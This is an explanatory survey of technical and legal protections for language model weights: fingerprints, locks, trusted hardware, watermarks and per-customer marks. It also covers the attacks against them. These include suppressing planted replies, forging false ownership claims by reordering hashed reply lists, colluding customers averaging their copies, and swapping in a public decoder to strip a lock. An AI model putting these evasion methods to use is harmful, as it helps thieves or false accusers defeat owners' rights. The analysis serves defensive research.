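Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal for a thief who controls both the weights and everything the service returns. They also assume that a court case will reveal some secret questions, which the thief can share with others who want to remove the fingerprint. The scheme adds a trusted registration authority and a judge:

1. The authority picks a random key of 32 hexadecimal characters and uses it to set up an encoder, a small network that scrambles text. It gives the owner the encoder and some secret passages.
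2. The owner trains the model to turn the scrambled passages back into readable text. The model writes its answer in an error-correcting code, which allows recovery of a message after some of its symbols have changed.
3. In a dispute, the judge scrambles one of the passages, sends it to the suspect service, and corrects errors in the reply.
4. If the result is similar enough to the passage, the judge decides that the model is stolen. The next case uses a different passage.

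The encoder isn't stored in the model file, so the thief can't read it there. Each passage tests the same general skill, so making the model forget one passage shouldn't remove the others. Because the judge checks for similarity rather than an exact match, deleting or replacing a few words isn't enough to avoid detection.

Xiong and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate for iSeal on 12 models of up to 13 billion weights, against more than ten attacks. These included training the model to forget a revealed passage, paraphrasing its replies, and swapping letters for lookalikes. The two older methods in the comparison lost much or all of their fingerprint. Wrong keys never triggered iSeal's fingerprint, even when they differed from the real key by a single character.

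The fingerprint lowered scores on a set of language tests, from 60 to 59 percent for LLaMA2-13B and from 64 to 55 percent for Mistral-7B. The scrambled questions are strings of hexadecimal characters that hardly any customer would send, so a host could refuse them, as in Nasery and colleagues' attacks on strange-looking questions. The attacks that Xiong and colleagues describe change the model or its replies instead of blocking the input. Their security argument also depends on the thief seeing only a few passages. The encoder in their experiments is linear, the easiest kind of function to work out from examples, so repeated court cases might reveal it.

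### False ownership claims

A dishonest accuser can exploit fingerprints too. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied image models, where a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make many independently trained networks give the same wrong answer. An accuser could alter a picture of a dog until several of their own models label it a ship, then register the picture and that label as a fingerprint. When a competitor releases a model that makes the same mistake, the accuser can present the match and the earlier registration date as evidence of copying.

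Liu, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and found that this weakness comes from the design they share. When the researchers tested several of the schemes, their false ownership claims succeeded in realistic settings, including against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. A judge could guard against this by testing the accuser's pictures on other independent models. If those match as well, the fingerprint is not evidence of copying.

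The hash in Chain & Hash prevents an accuser from choosing the replies directly, but the low threshold still makes a false claim possible. Suppose an accuser finds ten questions that someone else's model already answers with phrases from the list of replies. Reordering the list changes every hash, and about 1 reordering in 1,500 will produce the two matches needed by chance. A computer can try that many in well under a second. To rule this out, owners can publish a dated hash of their questions and replies before the suspect model exists, or require all ten to match.

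Dates also matter when a model contains two fingerprints. Sutton and colleagues point out that anyone can add their own stain to a finished model without training it, so the thief may be able to show one too. The owner then has to produce an earlier version that contains only the owner's stain.

### OML 1.0: a deposit and secret tests

In OML 1.0, Cheng and colleagues use fingerprints to enforce a licence. A company that wants to host a model signs the licence, puts down a deposit and agrees to get permission for every use. Independent testers then send secret questions to its public service. If the service gives a planted reply to a question with no record of permission, the company loses its deposit.

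If a host fails to report a fraction α of its queries, the chance that n independent tests catch it is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If a host hides 10 percent of its queries, 20 tests have an 88 percent chance of detecting it, and 44 tests have a 99 percent chance. If it hides 1 percent, a 99 percent chance of detection requires 459 tests. With 20 tests, a host that stands to gain $10,000 by hiding 10 percent would lose money on average if detection meant forfeiting a deposit of more than about $11,400.

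Cheng and colleagues planted about 1,000 fingerprints in a model with around 7 billion weights while keeping its accuracy close to the original's. When they planted up to 2,000, at least half generally survived ordinary fine-tuning, which may leave enough for repeated testing.

The scheme can only deter misuse, because the model answers equally well with or without permission. A thief who never signed the licence has no deposit to lose, and testers can't reach a copy that someone runs privately. The formula also works only if the host can't tell tests from ordinary questions. A host that can recognise tests could report only those, or suppress the planted replies. Nasery and Contente worked on both OML and the suppression attacks.

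### What an owner can do with a match

A match shows where a model probably came from, but not how the accused party got it. In a lawsuit, a match found through an API may help persuade a court to order an inspection of the weights and training records, which are better evidence.

If the suspect accepted a licence or customer agreement, the owner can sue for breach of contract. A separate fingerprint for each customer can show whose copy leaked. Customers might compare copies and suppress the replies that differ, so Russinovich and colleagues suggest that every two copies share at least two fingerprint questions. For 100 customers, this takes 9,900 questions, with 198 in each copy. But a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so after a leak like miqu, the owner may have a claim against the customer but not against strangers who downloaded the file.

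The owner can sue some of those strangers under trade-secret law. In the United States, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, and the weights must have economic value because they are secret. The owner can then sue someone who obtained or used them knowing, or having reason to know, that they were stolen. The European Union has similar rules. Openly released weights don't qualify, and weights that leak widely may no longer count as secret. The law also allows independent development, so a false match could put an innocent company through an expensive case.

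A takedown request is faster. Under US copyright law, a hosting site that removes material after a valid notice can avoid liability for it. The person who posted the material can object, and the site may then restore it unless the owner sues. Meta sent such notices after the LLaMA leak, but they rest on the claim that copyright covers the weights.

Whether copyright protects a model's weights is unsettled. American copyright law protects original human expression, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that effort and expense alone are not enough. Training computes the weights automatically, and no one chooses their individual values. Owners can reply that people choose the training data, architecture and training goals, and that copyright protects compiled software even though a machine produces the file. But compiled software is a translation of code that a person wrote, and weights have no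 such original. If courts reject copyright in weights, the owner of an openly released model will be unable to rely on copyright or secrecy, and even a perfect fingerprint match may support little more than a claim under the licence.

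## What each protection leaves to the person who has the weights

Suppose a developer has trained a language model with 70 billion weights from scratch and has never published any version of it. The developer might sell access through an API or license copies to customers, and it can lose control of the model in six ways:

1. An outsider copies the file but doesn't have the key.
2. An insider copies both the file and the key.
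3. A licensed customer passes on a working copy.
4. A rival queries the API and never touches the weights.
5. A thief with the file but no key fine-tunes the model and sells it as a service.
6. A thief with the file but no key uses the model privately and publishes nothing.

| Protection | 1. Outsider, file only | 2. Insider, file and key | 3. Customer shares a copy | 4. Rival queries the API | 5. Thief sells a service | 6. Thief uses it privately |
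|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API gating | No effect | No effect | Prevents | Delays | No effect | No effect |
| Lock: withheld weights | Delays | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays | Delays |
| Lock: secret phrase | Delays briefly | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays briefly | Delays briefly |
| Lock: key in trusted hardware | Prevents | No effect | Prevents | No effect | Prevents | Prevents |
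| Lock on fine-tuning | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays | No effect |
| Lock on one ability | Delays that ability | No effect | Delays abilities not paid for | No effect | Delays that ability | Delays that ability |
| Output watermark | No effect | No effect | No effect | May reveal | May reveal | No effect |
| Fingerprint | No effect | No effect | May reveal which customer | Usually no effect | May reveal | No effect |

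API gating prevents the third case only because customers never receive a copy. Locks don't affect a rival with an account, because the server unlocks the model before it answers. A lock on fine-tuning has no key to steal, but an insider can take the original, unlocked weights.

The hardware row covers designs in which the owner encrypts the weights and only a confidential GPU decrypts them. For these, "prevents" is accurate until someone breaks the hardware. For designs that leave disguised weights on an ordinary GPU, "delays" would be more accurate. The row for single abilities covers methods that encrypt neurons. It excludes adapters that only add refusals, because a thief can delete them.

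A watermark can reveal that a service runs stolen weights only if the owner built the mark into the weights, because the thief chooses the software that runs them. Fingerprints usually don't identify a model distilled from the original, because it has different weights and was probably never trained on the secret questions.

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a published comparison of these protections. It covers models on drones, medical monitors and other devices that an attacker might capture, and lists which attackers each defence addresses and what it leaves open. The gap it lists for watermarks and fingerprints is private use, and the gap for models tied to particular hardware is an attacker who queries the device and builds a substitute. Cheng and colleagues rate five ways of building an OML model. They consider trusted hardware strong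 against someone who has the weights, and fingerprints a partial protection that works only after the fact. Both comparisons are expert judgements. No published study appears to have tested all these protections on the same language model, giving one attacker an equal budget against each.

### Private use and insiders

An owner can check for a watermark or fingerprint only with some of the model's text, its answers to secret questions, or the suspect model file. A company that runs a stolen model on its own machines to write internal reports gives the owner none of these, so the accuracy of the owner's detector makes no difference.

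Keys that identify their users have the same limit. *Turn Passive to Active* (2023), a survey of locks, describes a scheme that gives each customer a small network that adds a faint pattern to every picture. The pattern unlocks the model and contains a code that identifies the customer. The owner needs one of these pictures to read the code, and a customer who runs the model locally has no reason to send one.

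Locking a model lets its developer guard a smaller key instead of a huge file. This helps only while the key and the file are kept apart. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, dividing the key among several parties. If rebuilding it takes any three of five people, a dishonest employee among them needs two accomplices. But the developer's servers must unlock the model to answer customers, so an employee who can read their memory can copy the unlocked weights without ever seeing the key.

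Hiding the key in hardware may not be enough to protect a locked model. *LLA* (2025) argues that an owner can safely publish the architecture and all the locked weights if the key is in tamper-proof hardware. But Oesch and colleagues describe an attack on HPNN, an earlier lock of this type, in which other researchers recovered information about the key without reading it from the hardware. The attack used the architecture, the locked weights and queries that returned output scores.

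### Revoking access

The owner of an API can revoke access by closing an account. With trusted hardware, the owner can stop renewing a customer's permission to run the model, but has to choose how long each permission lasts. If it lasts 30 days, a customer may keep using the model for up to 30 days after the owner cancels the licence, and an honest customer can stay offline for at most 30 days. A one-day permission gives the owner more control but makes the model unsuitable for a ship or a remote clinic. Oesch and colleagues warn that interrupting a healthy heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack, so the owner has to decide in advance what a disconnected device may keep doing.

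This kind of control is beginning to reach the market. The company OPAQUE has published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for tying weights to approved hardware. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the owner sets the conditions for releasing the weights, and that the system must check those conditions before the model receives its first request. The system must also handle software updates and expired permissions. But according to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it doesn't show that the standard works on real hardware.

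Simpler products already exist. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that OpenVINO and Windows ML, two software packages for running models, support encrypted models, but only in certain formats and with their own software. There seems to be no public example of a company selling a large language model with withheld weights or a secret phrase as its main protection.

Issuing new keys doesn't protect a copy that a customer has already unlocked. *SecureGate* (2026), a design for controlling when a language model reveals personal data, can replace a key without retraining the model, but old copies would still work with their old keys. Oesch and colleagues make the same point about captured devices, where revocation can cut off future keys and updates but can't recall weights that someone has extracted.

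If all customers share a key, one leak unlocks every copy of that version. Separate keys limit the damage only if each one also depends on something the customer can't copy, such as an account on the owner's server or a particular chip. Otherwise, if one of 300 customers leaks both their locked file and its key, anyone who obtains the pair has the same model that the other 299 locked files contain.

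### Offline use, privacy, inspection and cost

Some customers insist on a local copy of the model, the only kind that works without a connection. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, reports that air-gapped servers, which have no outside connection, and providers' promises to keep no data have become vital to some big users of AI. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that rules in fields such as healthcare and finance often limit what a company may send to an outside server. They add that local models need more maintenance and have to fit the customer's hardware.

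An API can offer more privacy than it usually does. Cohere now uses confidential computing in Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see the customer's data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The company plans to publish the software that runs the service so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data. This gives customers much of the privacy of a local copy, but they still can't use the model offline. It may also make distillation harder to detect, unless the checks for it run inside the protected hardware.

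Auditors who check that software still can't examine the model's weights. If an owner publishes a model protected only by a watermark or fingerprint, outside researchers can study all of it. A fine-tuning lock also leaves the weights readable, but it makes it more expensive to test what further training could bring out, which is an important safety test. A model with 5 percent of its weights missing is poorly suited to research because it behaves so differently from the one customers use.

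Most of these protections add little overhead when the model runs. Withheld weights add none once the customer has restored them, and a secret phrase adds a few tokens to each prompt. With an API, the owner pays for all the computing and charges for it. Confidential GPUs usually slow a large language model only slightly. Defending a chip against someone who measures its power use adds much more overhead. Oesch and colleagues cite designs that hide a network's calculations by splitting each sensitive value into random shares. This made a combined measure of chip area and delay 4.7 to 5.4 times as large.

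### A lock together with an enclave

Wang and colleagues argue that AdaLoc and trusted hardware complement each other. Google's Private AI Compute, for example, runs Gemini models inside trusted execution environments, and a lock could protect any copy stored outside them. With AdaLoc, only the values of the withheld weights need secure memory.

The combination does cover a weakness. A customer who has AdaLoc's key in ordinary storage can unlock the model at once. If the key is in an enclave, the customer has to break the enclave or repair the locked file. But either is enough. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one success is

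1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

or 19 percent. It would be only 1 percent if the attacker had to do both. If the owner encrypted the whole file and decrypted it only inside the enclave, the attacker would have to break the enclave, which leaves 10 percent.

AdaLoc needs far less secure memory than full encryption because most of the network can run outside the enclave. But this lets a customer record what goes into and comes out of the protected part, then train a replacement on those examples. Wang and colleagues didn't include this attack in their repair test. Their attacker only fine-tuned the locked file and reached at most 26.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.26 percent for an authorised user.

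### A lock together with a watermark

*PCDiff* (Gai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines a lock with watermarks in the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. The generator first makes a compressed version of a picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. PCDiff adds layers to the decoder that need a 128-bit key. Without the key, the pictures should be poor. If an owner finds a picture made with the key, they can check it for a watermark.

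Without the right key, the locked model still works but makes worse pictures. Gai and colleagues used a score called FID to measure how far the locked model's pictures were from the original model's, with lower scores meaning closer. Across three versions of the lock, the score was 8.5 to 11.3 with the right key and 34.8 to 44.3 with a wrong one. Pictures made with a wrong key had visible faults and distorted colours but still resembled the normal ones. The lock also made generation about 10 to 59 percent slower, depending on the version.

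Two of the three watermarks tested, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, are in the random noise from which a picture is generated. The lock didn't affect their detection on unaltered pictures. The third, Stable Signature, is in the decoder, which the lock also changes. The lock reduced the share of Stable Signature's bits that the owner could read correctly from 98 to 90 percent on unaltered pictures, and from 89 to 63 percent when 30 percent of the picture was randomly deleted. Guessing would get 50 percent of the bits right.

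Gai and colleagues say that the time needed to crack the lock grows exponentially with the number of added layers. Their own formula gives much slower growth. An attacker who doesn't know which layers are original has to try

C(m + 2, 2) + (n + 1)³

combinations, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and m and n are the numbers of added layers of two types. For the largest version, m is 18 and n is 7, which gives 190 + 512 = 702. At about 10.5 seconds per trial, that takes roughly two hours. The two numbers should probably be multiplied, since the attacker must get both choices right at once. That gives 97,280 combinations, or about 12 days on one chip.

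A thief may not need to search, because the lock is in the decoder and Stable Diffusion's original decoder is public. The thief could try swapping it in. Gai and colleagues didn't test this or try to repair the decoder by fine-tuning. If the swap works, it removes both the lock and Stable Signature. The other two watermarks wouldn't help, because the thief's own software would supply ordinary noise. The combination is therefore useful for tracing pictures made by authorised users, but may give little protection against someone who has the file.

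### A different copy for each customer

A separate mark for each customer can show whose copy leaked, but the cost depends on how the owner makes the copies. The 2024 survey *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* describes a method that distils a separate model for each user, which would be far too expensive for a large language model with hundreds of customers.

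*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) proposes PPMoE, a method that takes much less compute. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. PPMoE gives each customer a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values. The owner trains 64 adapters once, one for every value at every position, and merges 16 of them into each customer's copy. When a prompt begins with a secret trigger, the matching adapter makes the router choose a particular expert, which reveals one symbol of the code.

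For OLMoE, the smallest of the five models tested, training the adapters took 1.3 hours on one chip, and making each new copy took 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer. With 10,000 customers, the owner identified every unaltered copy. Using only text from an API, the owner recovered 234 of 240 codes in full. The models kept 96.9 percent of their accuracy on average, though one model's programming score fell from 55.8 to 49.9 percent. The code also survived fine-tuning, but the test ran for only 300 steps of two examples each, and a thief preparing a commercial service might train for much longer.

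Customers can also work together to obscure the code by averaging the weights of their copies. If one copy has the value 0 at some position and another has 2, the average contains both adapters at half strength. The owner can then look for a group of customers whose codes would produce that mixture. With the 16-symbol code and 10,000 customers, Liu and colleagues identified every member of groups of up to five.

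An eight-symbol code couldn't reliably identify even a pair of customers, probably because it allows too few distinct mixtures. At each position, two copies can agree on any of four values or differ in any of six ways, which gives 10 possible mixtures per symbol and 10⁸, or 100 million, for the whole code. But 10,000 customers form about 50 million pairs, so many pairs produce the same mixture as another pair. Doubling the code's length raises the number of mixtures to 10¹⁶.

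Liu and colleagues tested only averaging, and they needed the suspect's weights to trace a group. *BlackCATT* (2026) studies image classifiers that several data owners train together. Ordinary marks for each copy worked about as well as *BlackCATT*'s own method against a single leaker but failed when participants colluded. *BlackCATT* also tested an attack other than averaging, in which colluders build a model by taking each layer from a randomly chosen copy. Its method mostly withstood this attack, but the paper notes that a participant could instead leak an earlier, slightly worse version with a weaker mark.

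Even a correct match shows only whose copy leaked, not who leaked it. Someone may have stolen the file from an honest customer. With PPMoE, anyone at the developer who has the original model, the adapters and the list of codes can also make an exact duplicate of a customer's copy in seconds. An accused customer could reasonably ask the developer to rule out a leak by its own staff.

Customer-specific marks combine better with trusted hardware than with most locks. The hardware protects against private use, which a mark can't detect. If a customer breaks the hardware and publishes the weights, the mark is still in them and may identify the source. But if the customer breaks the hardware and keeps the model private, neither protection works.

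Protections can also interfere with each other. Oesch and colleagues discuss rearranging a model's weights every time a device starts, which makes it harder to learn them by measuring the chip's power use. But this changes the file's hash, so a simple tampering check would flag a device that nobody had tampered with. They conclude that researchers should test combinations of protections against attackers who adapt to them, because the benefits of each protection may not add up.
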